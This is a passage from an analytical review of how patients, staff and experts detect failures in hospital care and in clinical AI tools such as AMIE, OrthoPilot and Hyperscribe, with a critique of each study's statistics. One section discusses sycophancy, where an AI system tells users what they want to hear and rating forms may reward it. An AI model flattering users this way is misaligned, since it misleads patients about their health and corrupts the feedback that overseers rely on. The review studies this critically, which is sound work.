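Staff may also file reports mainly about familiar events. Kaveh Shojania, a patient safety expert, told the US government website PSNet that falls were probably the most commonly reported incident at most institutions where he had worked. He saw almost no point in reporting them because they are common enough for hospitals to study systematically.

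Hospital staff evidently know about errors that they do not enter in incident systems. When Khan and colleagues asked residents and nurses directly, in a survey that took less than a minute, staff reported 12.8 confirmed errors per 1,000 patient-days, similar to the families' 10.0. The ordinary incident systems at three of the hospitals recorded 1.7.

Complaints can reveal problems that occur when no hospital staff are watching. Gillespie and Reader (2018), in *Patient-Centered Insights*, analysed 1,110 healthcare complaints from across England. They mapped reported harm and near misses onto stages of care to find "hot spots" where these were concentrated. They also looked for "blind spots" that hospitals find difficult to monitor: problems before admission or after discharge, failures to act, and minor or systemic problems. A cancelled appointment, for example, may leave no record for a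 reviewer to read because the patient never arrives.

Gillespie and Reader identified blind spots by the kind of problem and did not check whether the hospital had missed each incident. Their results suggest where complaints are likely to reveal problems that hospitals miss, but they don't show how many there are. *An analysis of complaints about hospital care in the Republic of Ireland* found similar hot spots and blind spots. This makes it less likely that the English pattern was peculiar to one set of complaints, although people in both countries may tend to complain about the same things.

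Researchers who study complaints usually take them at face value. *Identifying hot spots for harm and blind spots across the care pathway*, which covers general practice, acknowledges that many complaints are not upheld but argues that this is "inconsequential", because the patient's decision to complain is itself relevant to improving quality. Taking complaints at face value is reasonable when a hospital is deciding where to look for problems, but it would be a mistake when counting failures, because a complaint about correct care would count as a detected failure.

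### Complaints as a warning about surgeons

Unconfirmed complaints can still be useful if they predict a separately measured outcome. In *Use of Unsolicited Patient Observations to Identify Surgeons With Increased Risk for Postoperative Complications*, Cooper, Guillamondegui and colleagues (2017) linked a database of unsolicited patient complaints to a national register of surgical outcomes. OR Manager (2017), a trade publication for operating room managers, reports that 3,501 of the 32,125 patients (11%) had a complication. After adjustment, the complication rate was 13.9% higher for patients of surgeons in the top quarter for complaints than for patients of surgeons in the bottom quarter.

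The 13.9% is a relative difference. If 10% of patients had complications under the quarter of surgeons with the fewest complaints, about 11.4% would under the quarter with the most, or roughly one extra complication for every 70 patients. If each quarter treated the same number of patients and the complication rate rose steadily between quarters, the surgeons with the most complaints would account for about 27% of all complications, compared with 25% by chance. Reviewing only these surgeons would therefore miss nearly three quarters of the complications.

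The reason for the link is also uncertain. A surgeon who is dismissive with patients may also discourage nurses from speaking up in the operating room, which would make complaints an early warning. But patients also complain after operations go badly. A surgeon with poor technique could have many complaints because of past complications, and would continue to have both. In that case complaints would still help identify the surgeon, but courtesy training would not prevent further complications.

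### What patients and families miss

Families missed more than three quarters of the errors in the four children's hospitals. Some of these errors never reached the patient. For example, a doctor ordered the wrong dose of a migraine drug for a teenager, and staff corrected the order before anyone gave the drug. Only the record review found this error, and families could not have been expected to report it in a bedside interview.

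Patients can also misjudge technical harm that they have experienced. *Outcomes of vaginal hysterectomy for uterovaginal prolapse* compared how surgeons and patients rated recovery after 791 operations. Surgeons reported 11 severe complications. Patients rated six of these as severe, three as minor and two as no complication. The last two were bleeding inside the abdomen and weakness from an injured leg nerve. In most disagreements, though, the patient gave the worse rating. In 115 cases the patient reported a minor complication and the surgeon reported none. The ratings don't show whether these were ordinary discomforts of surgery or problems that the surgeon never heard about.

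The harms patients can report depend on when they are asked. An interview at discharge is too early to record an infection that develops at home, while an interview nine months later depends on memory. Clarridge and colleagues expected patients to under-report for this reason and because some were too ill during their stay to notice what was happening.

Other people notice problems but do not come forward, or are never asked. *Consumer perceptions of safety in hospitals* notes that older people are most at risk of adverse events but least likely to complain. In the Massachusetts interviews, people aged 75 or over were greatly over-represented among those who did not take part. In the children's hospitals, after adjustment for other differences, parents who had not finished high school reported errors at about a fifth of the rate of parents who had been to college. It seems unlikely that their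 children's care had so few errors. A hospital that focuses on the wards with the most reports may therefore neglect the patients who most need attention.

### From open reports to rating forms

Nearly all these findings come from interviews, free-text descriptions and complaints. They show that patients, families and staff know about failures that reviewers miss, but they don't show that five-point scales would reveal those failures. Satisfaction ratings are especially doubtful for this purpose. *The Postsurgical Clavien–Dindo Classification in Minor Surgery Can Improve Perception and Communication*, a study of eyelid surgery, found satisfaction in 49% of cases with a recorded complication.

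The way a hospital asks about incidents greatly affects how many people report one. About 26% of the families interviewed by Khan and colleagues reported an incident, compared with 9% in their earlier study, which used a written survey. A trial hotline at two other hospitals, available online or by telephone, drew reports from 0.04%. These were different patients, so the method does not explain the whole gap. Still, if a hospital adds a "report a problem" button to an AI system and receives no reports, that is only weak evidence that there are no problems.

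Specific questions can recover part of what an interview finds. The Massachusetts survey used three kinds, always in the same order:

| Question | Reports | Kept after review, without duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Did a particular part of your care (medicines, surgery or tests) cause problems? | 613 | 540 (88%) |
| Did you have any of 11 conditions, such as an infection, bleeding or nerve damage? | 344 | 300 (87%) |
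| Did you have to go back to hospital because of complications? | 54 | 5 (9%) |

Questions about particular conditions more than doubled the number of adverse events from surgery that patients reported, adding 151 to the earlier 141. Many patients who had said nothing about complications of surgery remembered nerve damage when the interviewer named it. The last question added little, partly because patients had already reported most of the events in response to earlier ones.

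A form for an AI system could follow the same approach, with questions for a nurse first about each use of the system ("Did you have to correct the medication list?") and then about consequences ("Did you repeat a test or telephone a colleague because something was missing?"). Tick-box lists of events are also practical on paper. Agoritsas, Bovier and Perneger (2005), in *Patient Reports of Undesirable Events During Hospitalization*, surveyed 1,518 former patients of a Swiss hospital by post about 27 possible events.

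The form would still need space for a description. *What words convey* (2019) examined patients' accounts of outpatient care and found that three quarters of them contained something a clinic could act on, and almost a third contained at least three such points. TAB already requires a comment with each concern, so it is closer to these reporting systems than an ordinary rating scale is.

Someone with clinical knowledge then has to check the descriptions, and in the children's hospitals only about half of the families' safety concerns were upheld. Reports about an AI system could be easier to check. If the hospital keeps the system's exact output, version number and source material, a reviewer can often tell whether a summary left out an allergy, even if only the patient noticed.

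## Experiments in which patients and experts judge the same AI output

In the hospital studies, patients and record reviewers often disagreed because they had seen different things. An experiment can remove that difference by giving both groups the same AI output. Any remaining disagreement comes from what the raters know, what they want or how strictly they score. But most such experiments also remove the patient's main advantage, first-hand experience of the care, because the lay raters usually read about somebody else's illness.

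### Parents and cardiologists

*Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Clinical Summaries Through a Dual-Perspective Framework* (Han, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) is based on the notes of 50 patients in a paediatric cardiac intensive care unit. GPT-4o mini, a small language model from OpenAI, used language meant for families to summarise the changes between two consecutive daily notes. Two cardiologists (from a group of eight) and two parents of heart patients (from a group of ten) read each summary next to the original notes. The researchers call this a 360° framework, but it has only two rater groups, and helpfulness was the only quality that both groups rated.

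On a scale from 1 to 4, parents rated the summaries 3.25 to 3.36 on three questions about helpfulness. Cardiologists rated them 2.97 when asked how helpful a summary would be for a family. The difference is statistically significant but modest. The reported test statistic implies that a randomly chosen parent's score would be higher than a randomly chosen cardiologist's about 61% of the time, counting ties as half. The test treated 200 scores from only 18 people as independent, so two or three strict cardiologists could account for much of the gap.

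Only the cardiologists rated accuracy (3.19) and completeness (3.04), so the paper has no parent ratings to support its statement that cardiologists judged accuracy less favourably than parents did.

Han and colleagues conclude that reviews by clinicians alone may underestimate how useful such summaries are, which would mean missing a benefit rather than a failure. The clearest failure in the study was the reading level. The researchers had asked the model to write for American grades 6 to 8 (roughly ages 11 to 14), but a standard readability formula put the summaries at grade 10.6. Parents still rated readability 3.36 out of 4. Some of them came from a parents' advocacy group and may have been familiar with medical language. The parents also read about other people's children, so they could not notice if a summary contradicted what a doctor had told them.

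### A chatbot judged by its own users

In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) at Google recruited users of the company's health app who wanted to prepare for their own doctor's appointments. They randomly assigned each user to a chatbot with minimal instructions or to one of two versions of a visit-preparation agent. The agent asks about the patient's situation, explains what to expect, suggests questions for the doctor and writes a summary. All three ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

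The analysis covers 866 conversations with 802 adults. Participants filled in a survey after 460 of the conversations. Three primary care clinicians, who did not know the study design, divided up 272 completed conversations, and each rated their share alone.

| Positive rating (4 or 5 out of 5) | Raters | Minimal chatbot | Visit-preparation agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt prepared for the visit | Participants | 57.0% | 73.8% |
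| Confident about what to ask | Participants | 67.1% | 81.4% |
| Satisfied with the tool | Participants | 62.0% | 74.0% |
| Comprehensive at every step | Clinicians | 50.6% | 67.2% |
| Suited to the patient's situation | Clinicians | 90.4% | 98.9% |
| Medically safe at every step | Clinicians | 96.4% | 93.7% |

Both groups preferred the agent, and every difference except the one in safety was significant. But participants' ratings had little relation to clinicians' ratings of the same conversations, with nearly all correlations between −0.3 and 0.3. Two groups can therefore prefer the same product without agreeing on which conversations went well.

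Tan and colleagues' data do not establish their inference that user-perceived helpfulness and clinical quality are independent. They tested whether each correlation exceeded 0.3, so a real correlation of 0.2 would have failed the test. The clinicians' ratings were also bunched near the top of the scale. Every summary received a 5 for safety, which made a correlation with safety impossible to calculate.

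Unreliable ratings would have weakened the correlations further. Suppose one clinician's rating had the reliability of a single Team Observation rater (0.34), and a participant's rating were as stable as patients' scores in the GMC study (0.83). A true correlation of 0.5 would then appear as 0.5 × √(0.34 × 0.83), or 0.27. The results are compatible with a moderate relationship between clinicians' and participants' opinions.

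The two-week follow-up survey came closest to revealing something that the clinicians could not detect. Of the 46 agent users who had seen a doctor by then, ten did not give a positive rating for how well the visit matched what the agent had led them to expect. A clinician reading the conversation can judge whether a forecast is sensible, but not whether it came true. However, ten people are too few to support a firm conclusion, and a visit can differ from a good forecast.

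We learn little from either source about the people who left early. About 42% of the conversations ended before the preparation was complete, and the clinicians reviewed none of these. Some participants may have left because they had what they needed, and others because the chatbot kept asking the wrong questions.

### Differences between professional groups

Clinicians also differ among themselves. Spiess, Zitu and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Reasoning AI for Oncology Treatment Planning*, evaluated OncoBrain, a system that drafts cancer treatment plans. Three groups completed 173 reviews on a common form: five subspecialist oncologists, 14 other physicians and eight advanced practice providers (typically nurse practitioners and physician assistants). The average scores are out of 5:

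| Item | Subspecialists | Other physicians | Advanced practice providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched evidence and guidelines | 4.60 | 4.56 | 4.70 |
| No safety or misinformation concerns | 4.80 | 4.40 | 4.60 |
| Fitted smoothly into workflow | 4.50 | 3.94 | 4.00 |
| Saved time | 5.00 | 3.89 | 3.60 |

The groups nearly agree on the evidence but differ by up to 1.4 points on time saved. A hospital that had asked only the subspecialists would have expected the tool to save everyone time.

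Much of that gap may have other causes, though. The subspecialists reviewed a separate set of 50 cases, all within their own fields. All 200 of their ratings on four items, including time saved, were the maximum of five. This looks more like five people's general opinion of the product than a judgement of each plan. The other two groups differed by only 0.29 points on time saved and 0.06 on workflow.

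The reviewers also seem to have been co-authors. The cancer centre's part of the author list contains 19 physicians and eight advanced practice providers, the same numbers as among the reviewers. Four other authors list an affiliation with the company behind OncoBrain.

The cases were synthetic, so the scores for time saved are guesses about work that nobody had done with the tool. In the written comments, a minority of clinicians reported mismatched citations when they typed follow-up questions. Someone who read only the finished treatment plans would not have found this problem.

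### Lay readers and inaccurate medical answers

The experiments so far asked lay people mainly about their experience. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) asked them whether answers were valid, which is closer to asking them to find errors. NEJM AI later published the work as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (2025).

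The researchers took 150 questions that people had put to doctors on the website HealthTap and had GPT-3, an early language model, answer them too. Four physicians marked each AI answer as accurate, maybe accurate or inaccurate. By their combined marks, 56% had high accuracy and 44% low. In the main experiment, 96 participants each read ten questions and answers, drawn from 30 of each type, without knowing who had written them:

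| Lay readers' judgement | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy AI answers | Low-accuracy AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

If "not valid" counts as a flag, a single lay reader correctly flagged 13% of the low-accuracy AI answers and wrongly flagged 5% of the high-accuracy ones. Readers rejected the doctors' answers slightly more often than the low-accuracy AI answers, but the difference was not significant.

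More readers would help somewhat. If ten people judged each answer independently and two rejections counted as a warning, as two concerns do in TAB, they would flag about 38% of the low-accuracy answers and 9% of the high-accuracy ones. But many readers probably find the same fluent phrasing persuasive, so the real gain would be smaller.

The physicians' ratings are less reliable than they look. An answer rated "maybe" three times and "accurate" once counted as low accuracy, so that category includes doubtful answers as well as wrong ones. The physicians also knew they were rating AI text. Six other physicians, who rated the AI and doctors' answers without knowing the source, found no significant difference in accuracy. Three of the original four rated the AI answers significantly lower. Some answers may therefore have ended up in the low-accuracy group because the physicians knew they came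 from an AI.

Even so, the experiment gives little reason to expect lay readers to catch factual errors, and catching them should be the main strength of expert review. But an expert marking the same answers would not know how willing people were to act on them.

### When the public has to act on the answer

A trial led by the University of Oxford and published in Nature Medicine tested how people use a chatbot's advice. The heise article *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* reports that 1,298 people in Britain each received one of ten medical scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache. They had to name a possible condition and choose a course of action, from treating themselves to calling an ambulance. Three groups used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and people in a control group used any other source they chose.

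| Stage | Cases in which a relevant condition came up |
|---|---|
| Chatbots working alone from the scenario | 94.9% |
| Chatbots' replies to participants | 65% to 73% |
| Final answers of participants with a chatbot | At most 34.5% |
| Final answers of the control group | 47% |

The percentage falls by roughly 22 to 30 points between the top two rows. Participants often left out information that the chatbot needed. The percentage falls by at least another 30 points between the chatbot's reply and the participant's final answer. According to the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026), replies often mixed good and bad information, and users struggled to tell them apart.

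An expert who read only the chatbots' answers to complete scenarios would have missed both problems. Reading the participants' conversations would reveal the incomplete questions, but finding the misunderstanding required asking participants what they had concluded. Expert review would have done better on the course of action, where the chatbots alone were right in only 56.3% of cases. Each group of participants was right about 43% of the time.

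The participants did not report these failures; the researchers found them by comparing participants' decisions with the right answers. The trial strongly supports testing AI systems with real users, but it does not show that those users' ratings would have revealed the failures, since a person who wrongly concludes that a headache is harmless may still be satisfied with the conversation.

Some failures show up only when someone compares different users' conversations. AAP's *Not a real doctor* describes two men who asked an AI tool about a brain bleed. The tool urged one to seek immediate medical attention and told the other to rest in a quiet room. Each man saw only his own answer, so neither could notice the contradiction.

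Ute Schmid, a professor at the University of Bamberg, told heise that the figure for chatbots working alone was somewhat misleading because people with experience of language models had probably written those queries. That is a fair reason not to blame everything on the participants, but it does not affect the comparison with the control group. The age of the models matters more, because newer ones may ask better questions or give clearer advice, and both losses could now be quite different in size. The participants also worked from a script, whereas people with real symptoms can describe details that a scenario leaves out.

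### Label effects

A label effect is a change in ratings caused by telling raters that the output came from an AI system. Researchers isolate it by changing only the stated author of a text. Reis, Reis and Kunde did this in two experiments with 2,280 people, reported in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024). Everyone read the same four exchanges about topics such as giving up smoking, attributed to a physician, an AI system, or a physician working with AI.

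Both labels that mentioned AI lowered the ratings for reliability and empathy. In the first experiment, the AI label lowered reliability by 0.28 standard deviations. This means a random person who saw the physician label would give a higher rating than a random person who saw the AI label about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the label made no difference. People were also less willing to follow the advice, but they found it just as easy to understand, so the label apparently did not produce a pure halo effect, which would have lowered every rating.

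*Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) later compared the effects of the stated author and the text itself on satisfaction, in a survey of 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University's health system. Satisfaction was 0.30 points higher on a five-point scale for replies by GPT-3.5 than for replies by physicians. It was 0.13 points lower when the stated author was AI rather than a human. The two effects did not interact significantly, so an accurately labelled AI reply would still score about 0.17 points higher than an accurately labelled human one.

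Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, found the same pattern among 1,454 people who rated answers from a public medical forum. ChatGPT's answers scored 3.65 out of 5 for empathy when readers believed a physician had written them and 3.30 when they believed a chatbot had. The physicians' answers scored 2.58 and 2.33, respectively. The comparison was somewhat uneven because the physicians' answers were much more hurried, according to independent coders.

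These experiments probably overstate how much a label matters in practice. Ruben and colleagues kept only participants who could correctly name the supposed author, as did Reis and colleagues in their second experiment. Many patients may never read a line about AI at the bottom of a message.

In other settings, the label can affect how people judge the doctor as well as the text. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults judged a physician to be less competent, trustworthy and empathic if the description mentioned any use of AI, even for administration. A low rating for an AI-assisted service could therefore partly reflect how people see the doctor who uses it.

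A label does not seem to help people find errors either. When Shekar and colleagues varied the stated source, the physician label raised trust in the high-accuracy AI answers, but no label significantly changed trust in the low-accuracy ones. Honest disclosure has other justifications, such as the patient's right to know.

A hospital that compares ratings of a chatbot with ratings of a doctor has to allow for how the labels "AI" and "doctor" affect those ratings. This matters less when the hospital compares two versions of a system that patients know is AI, because both versions carry the same label.

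### Answers that people expect or want to hear

In AI research, sycophancy is a system's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. If users rate agreeable answers higher, a rating form could reward sycophancy instead of detecting it. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) tested a related preference for advice that fits common expectations.

In one study, 1,502 American adults saw conversations in which a fictional person asked for health advice from a human nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. Some participants saw intuitive advice, such as going to the emergency room for chest discomfort. Others saw advice that was also accurate but went against common expectations, such as treating acid reflux because the circumstances made a heart attack unlikely. People found the intuitive advice more credible, especially in the chest-pain scenario. Whether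 the advice was intuitive affected its credibility about as much as the stated source did, and sometimes more.

A system could therefore get lower ratings because its advice is correct. For example, if a hospital corrected a chatbot that had been sending too many people to the emergency department, the new advice might be medically better but rated worse.

This is only indirect evidence about sycophancy, because the participants judged advice to someone else, and the advice agreed or disagreed with common sense rather than with an opinion they had just expressed. Preferring the emergency room for chest pain can also be sensible caution, since a reader cannot check that a heart attack is unlikely. A direct test would ask users to state a belief, randomly assign them an answer that confirms or corrects it, and compare their ratings with the answer's accuracy.

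### Satisfaction and detection need different questions

The failures in these experiments came to light in quite different ways:

| Failure | How it came to light | Who missed it, or could not have seen it |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate or doubtful medical answers | Physicians' marks | Most lay readers |
| Summaries harder to read than requested | Readability formula | Parents, who rated them as readable |
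| A visit that did not go as the agent had led the patient to expect | Participants' follow-up survey | Clinicians reading the conversation |
| Mismatched citations in follow-up answers | Comments from clinicians who used the system | Anyone reading only the treatment plan |
| A correct suggestion that the user did not adopt | Comparison of the user's decision with the right answer | Experts reading the answer; probably the user too |
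| Contradictory advice to two people | Comparison of conversations | Each of the two users |

The table cannot show which group is better at detecting problems overall, because researchers usually asked experts about content and lay people about their experience. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes the same division in an experiment by Kim and others, in which six clinicians rated the quality and empathy of replies to patients while 30 lay people rated their satisfaction. If lay people report no errors in such a study, it may be because nobody asked them to look for any.

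Satisfaction is worth measuring because people may abandon a tool they dislike, but it depends strongly on manner. The meta-analysis *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* estimates the advantage of AI replies in empathy at about one standard deviation. The raters included patients, clinicians and third parties, so adding another rater group might not change the verdict on empathy much.

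A detection question is about something another person can check. A user's reply to "Did the answer ignore anything you had told it?" can lead a reviewer to the exact line in the conversation. The reply to "What will you do now, and how soon?" can reveal a dangerous misunderstanding even if the user doesn't know anything went wrong.

Combining the two kinds of question in one score would hide failures, because rare errors hardly change an average. In the Duke survey, AI-written text raised satisfaction by 0.30 points, which would be enough to offset a drop in ratings from 5 to 1 among about 7.5% of all users.

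## Clinical trials and deployments that asked patients, nurses and doctors about an AI system

A few studies have surveyed patients being treated for their own illnesses and staff who had to work with an AI system's output in live care. None appears to have used a complete, validated multisource instrument to evaluate the system. The closest attempt used only the patient half of such an instrument.

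### A questionnaire for doctors, applied to a chatbot

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE, a Google chatbot that takes a medical history and suggests possible diagnoses. At a primary care clinic in Boston, 100 adults exchanged text messages with AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment. A doctor watched each conversation live and spoke to the patient afterwards. The clinician due to see the patient received the transcript and a summary. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study.

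The analysis covers the 98 patients who also attended their appointment:

| Group | What they judged | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | The conversation, on the same day | 89 of 98 |
| Patients | AMIE and the appointment, after seeing the clinician | 88 of 98 |
| Treating clinicians | Whether AMIE's information was helpful, harmful or trustworthy | 60 of 98, including 16 who had not had a chance to read it |
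| Supervising doctors | Safety, during the conversation | All |
| Evaluating doctors | The conversation, diagnoses and treatment plans, afterwards | Three for each of the 98 cases |

Patients completed the GMC's patient questionnaire on the day of the conversation, with "chatbot" in place of "doctor". Nobody filled in the companion form for colleagues. The treating clinicians, the closest equivalent to colleagues for AMIE, answered a separate short survey. The study did not survey clinic nurses or reception staff.

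Some questions didn't suit a chatbot, and more than 20% of patients chose "cannot rate" or "does not apply" on four items. One of these asked whether AMIE provided appropriate treatment, which its designers had told it to leave to the clinician. The GMC's validation also doesn't necessarily apply to a chatbot, because it concerned differences between doctors.

On a five-point scale, the evaluating doctors gave AMIE the top mark for addressing the patient's concerns in all 98 conversations, for confirming the patient's understanding in 96, for maintaining the patient's welfare in 96 and for empathy in 92. Patients answered the same four questions and rated AMIE lower on each, though most of their ratings were still favourable.

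Brodeur and colleagues had data from patients, treating clinicians and evaluators about the same encounters, so they could have checked whether the conversations that worried one group also worried another. They report only each group's overall scores. The comparison would have been impossible for addressing concerns, because the evaluators gave every conversation the same score.

### Problems that only some of the raters reported

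Fewer than half of the patients thought that AMIE would keep their information confidential, or that it was honest and trustworthy. Most of the others were neutral, and fewer than 10% gave an unfavourable answer to any item on the GMC form. The evaluators' forms had no question about whether patients trusted AMIE, and the evaluators would not have learned this from a transcript.

Expert review missed patients' doubts about whether the chatbot was confidential. These doubts don't count as a fault that only patients detected, because a patient can doubt confidentiality without having found a leak. They still matter if they lead patients to leave things out. The doubts were much weaker in earlier AMIE studies with actors as patients, perhaps because actors had no private information at risk.

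Some treating clinicians said that the transcript arrived outside the time they set aside for preparation, so they had to review the same patient more than once. An evaluator who reads the conversation weeks later cannot see this workflow problem. Clinicians who had read AMIE's information completed 44 surveys about it, rating it helpful in 33, somewhat unhelpful in four and somewhat harmful in one. The published results do not explain the "somewhat harmful" rating, which a hospital would most want to follow up.

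The supervising doctors never had to stop any of the 100 conversations, although the true rate of conversations that need stopping could still be as high as about 3%. They stepped in with remarks three times, once to ask about symptoms to rule out an emergency, once to explain when the patient should seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE for telling a patient that a past operation was still to come.

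The evaluators' published ratings do not reflect that error. On whether AMIE explained clinical information accurately, 95 conversations were rated favourable or very favourable and three were not rated. But each published rating is the median of three evaluators' ratings, so ratings of 1, 5 and 5 become a 5. One evaluator may have caught the mistake, or all three may have thought it trivial or outside the question. TAB keeps each rater's concern and comment, which avoids this problem.

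The supervisors and the evaluators were all internal medicine doctors, and some served in both roles for different patients, so profession cannot explain why the supervisors noticed more, if they did. They may have noticed more because they were present, could question the patient and had a duty to act.

In a blinded comparison, the evaluators judged AMIE's treatment plans to be significantly less practical and less cost-effective than the clinicians' plans. Patients and treating clinicians could not have found this because the study did not show them AMIE's plans. Only a review of medical records eight weeks later showed that AMIE's list of possible diagnoses had left out the final diagnosis in 10 of the 98 cases.

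### Surveys about workload and satisfaction

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Grounded AI for Musculoskeletal Care*, surveyed far more people at Ruijin Hospital in Shanghai. Their system, OrthoPilot, searches hospital records and medical literature, then recommends diagnoses, orders and rehabilitation plans for orthopaedic patients. Over eight months from September 2025, they randomly assigned 8,240 inpatients to care with or without OrthoPilot. Doctors made all final decisions.

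| Group | Measure | Without OrthoPilot | With OrthoPilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 doctors | Mental demand of the work | 65 | 49 |
| | Frustration | 53 | 39 |
| 75 nurses | Daily time on documentation (score) | 3.93 | 2.95 |
| | Burden of documentation (score) | 3.40 | 2.57 |
| | Time to respond to patients' queries (score) | 2.61 | 2.57 (not significant) |
| 7,824 patients | Positive about the amount of information | 56% | 66% |
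| | Positive about the clarity of explanations | 53% | 63% |
| | Positive about rehabilitation guidance at discharge | 52% | 61% |

The patients' response rate was 95%. Li and colleagues report how many doctors and nurses replied, but not how many the hospital asked. Patients' ratings of staff attitude, patience and respect for their wishes did not differ significantly.

The patient survey avoids two common weaknesses of multisource feedback. The scores are not bunched near the top, so a difference could show, and random assignment should make lenient and strict patients about equally common in both groups. The staff results are weaker evidence because the same doctors and nurses answered about both conditions and presumably knew which was which.

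The p-values for patients are hard to reconcile with the size of the survey. If the 7,824 patients were split about equally, a rise from 56% to 66% would be roughly nine standard errors, and the p-value would be far below 0.001. The paper reports it only as below 0.05, although it marks stronger results separately. That difference would normally produce such a p-value with about 180 to 310 patients in each group. The test may have used only some of the replies, or, since it compared the whole scale, answers at the lower end may have moved in the opposite direction.

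The larger problem for detecting failures is that none of the survey's reported measures covers mistakes by OrthoPilot. Doctors rated their workload, nurses rated their paperwork, and patients rated their stay. Nurses would have been well placed to say whether anything was missing from postoperative orders and discharge plans, because they carry them out.

Some mistakes probably occurred during the trial. In a separate study at the same hospital, 30 doctors worked through 1,870 complex cases with and without OrthoPilot. Three doctors assessed each case and decided each of three diagnoses by majority. At least one diagnosis was wrong in 413 cases (22.1%) without OrthoPilot and 221 (11.8%) with it. This is a large improvement, but a hospital that relied on the trial's questionnaires would learn about the lighter workload and not the remaining errors.

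A study at Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, has a similar gap. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) evaluated AI Consult, a tool that checks clinicians' decisions during a visit and warns them of possible errors. The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, and its authors included staff of Penda and of OpenAI, whose model the tool uses. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

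Every clinician who had AI Consult and answered a survey said that it improved the quality of their care, and 75% said the improvement was substantial. They were right that care improved, but their answers don't show in which visits the tool gave bad advice or missed an error. Patients reported about a week later whether they felt better. Of those whose clinicians had the tool, 3.8% said they did not, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, a difference that was not statistically significant. The question was about the result of the visit, so patients could not use it to report AI Consult's mistakes.

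### Feedback that changed the system

Users gave more specific reports in open comments. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) analysed 107 comments that clinicians made over three months about Hyperscribe, which turns consultation audio into structured entries in the patient's electronic health record (EHR). Four of the paper's nine authors work for Canvas Medical, the company that makes Hyperscribe.

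The last column of the table below is an inference from what a reviewer would have available. Some comments covered more than one theme.

| Theme | Comments | Example | Could an expert with the note and transcript find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or inadequate entries in the record | 42 | A treatment plan only one sentence long | Yes |
| Controls and workflow | 22 | The user cannot stop a paused recording without resuming it first | No |
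| Too much or too little detail | 18 | A near-transcript instead of a summary | Yes, though clinicians' preferences differ |
| Words attributed to the wrong person | 8 | A father's psychiatric problems recorded as the patient's | Yes, but probably not from the note alone |
| Praise | 26 | Better capture of allergies and medical history | Yes |

The company also set up an expert review, in which 20 clinicians wrote 1,646 scoring guides for 823 cases, most of them from real consultations. The team used the guides to test each new version. The work took 919 hours, including onboarding and training. The reviewers, who had the transcripts, also found misattribution, such as a clinician's personal anecdote recorded as part of the patient's history. They could not have found the fault in the pause button, because the guides covered only the notes.

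Reviewers said treatment plans were especially hard to turn into scoring criteria, and one complained that the guides became too generic. Brief or missing plans were also a main concern for the clinicians who used Hyperscribe at work. Live feedback may therefore have helped most with treatment plans, where expert scoring was weakest, although nobody compared the two methods on the same notes.

In response to the comments, the developers rewrote the software's instructions so that it would distinguish between the patient, clinician and relatives, and switched to a speech recognition service that was better at telling speakers apart. They also replaced the recording controls and let users specify how they wanted notes to look. After a release in November 2024, complaints about misattribution and plans that lacked detail nearly stopped. Error reports fell from 79% of comments in September to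 30% in December, while positive comments rose from 14% to 45%.

Shah and colleagues regard this as evidence that their process works. The change in the mix of comments is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the error rate changed. Calculating that rate would require the number of notes the comments were drawn from. Frustrated users may also have stopped commenting or using the product. The monthly samples could be very small, since the percentages are consistent with as few as 14 comments in September and 20 in December.

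The expert scores suggest another explanation. The median score stayed at 83% to 84% through the first four test versions, which included changes to instructions and data structure, then rose to about 95% with newer underlying models. The researchers conclude that better models probably contributed more to quality than the other changes. The newer models might therefore have resolved some complaints even if nobody had read them.

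The paper lists 19 outcomes from investigations of the complaints. Six were improvements to the product, and seven were "customer education". Some users may well have set up the software incorrectly. But a supplier that investigates complaints about its own product decides which problems are the customer's fault, so a hospital should keep its own copy of the reports.

### Nurses and doctors as testers

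The largest group of professional raters, 5,969 nurses and 265 physicians, tested a system instead of working alongside it. In *Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)* (Bhimani, Miller and colleagues, 2025), they assessed more than 307,000 calls with a voice agent for non-diagnostic tasks. Hippocratic AI, which makes the agent, funded the work, and its staff wrote most of the paper. Bhimani, Miller and colleagues report that the share of calls with correct medical advice rose from about 80% in an early version to more than 99% in the latest.

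Testing on this scale can reveal faults that a small expert panel would probably never see. A fault that occurred in one of every 10,000 calls throughout the testing would appear about 30 times.

Even so, the study is closer to expert review than to MSF. The testers did not have to care for a patient based on what the agent said, so they could not report that a message reached the ward too late or that a patient misunderstood the advice and missed a dose. The number of nurses therefore does not indicate how much we can learn from the study about working with the agent.

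### Who gave the ratings, and under what conditions

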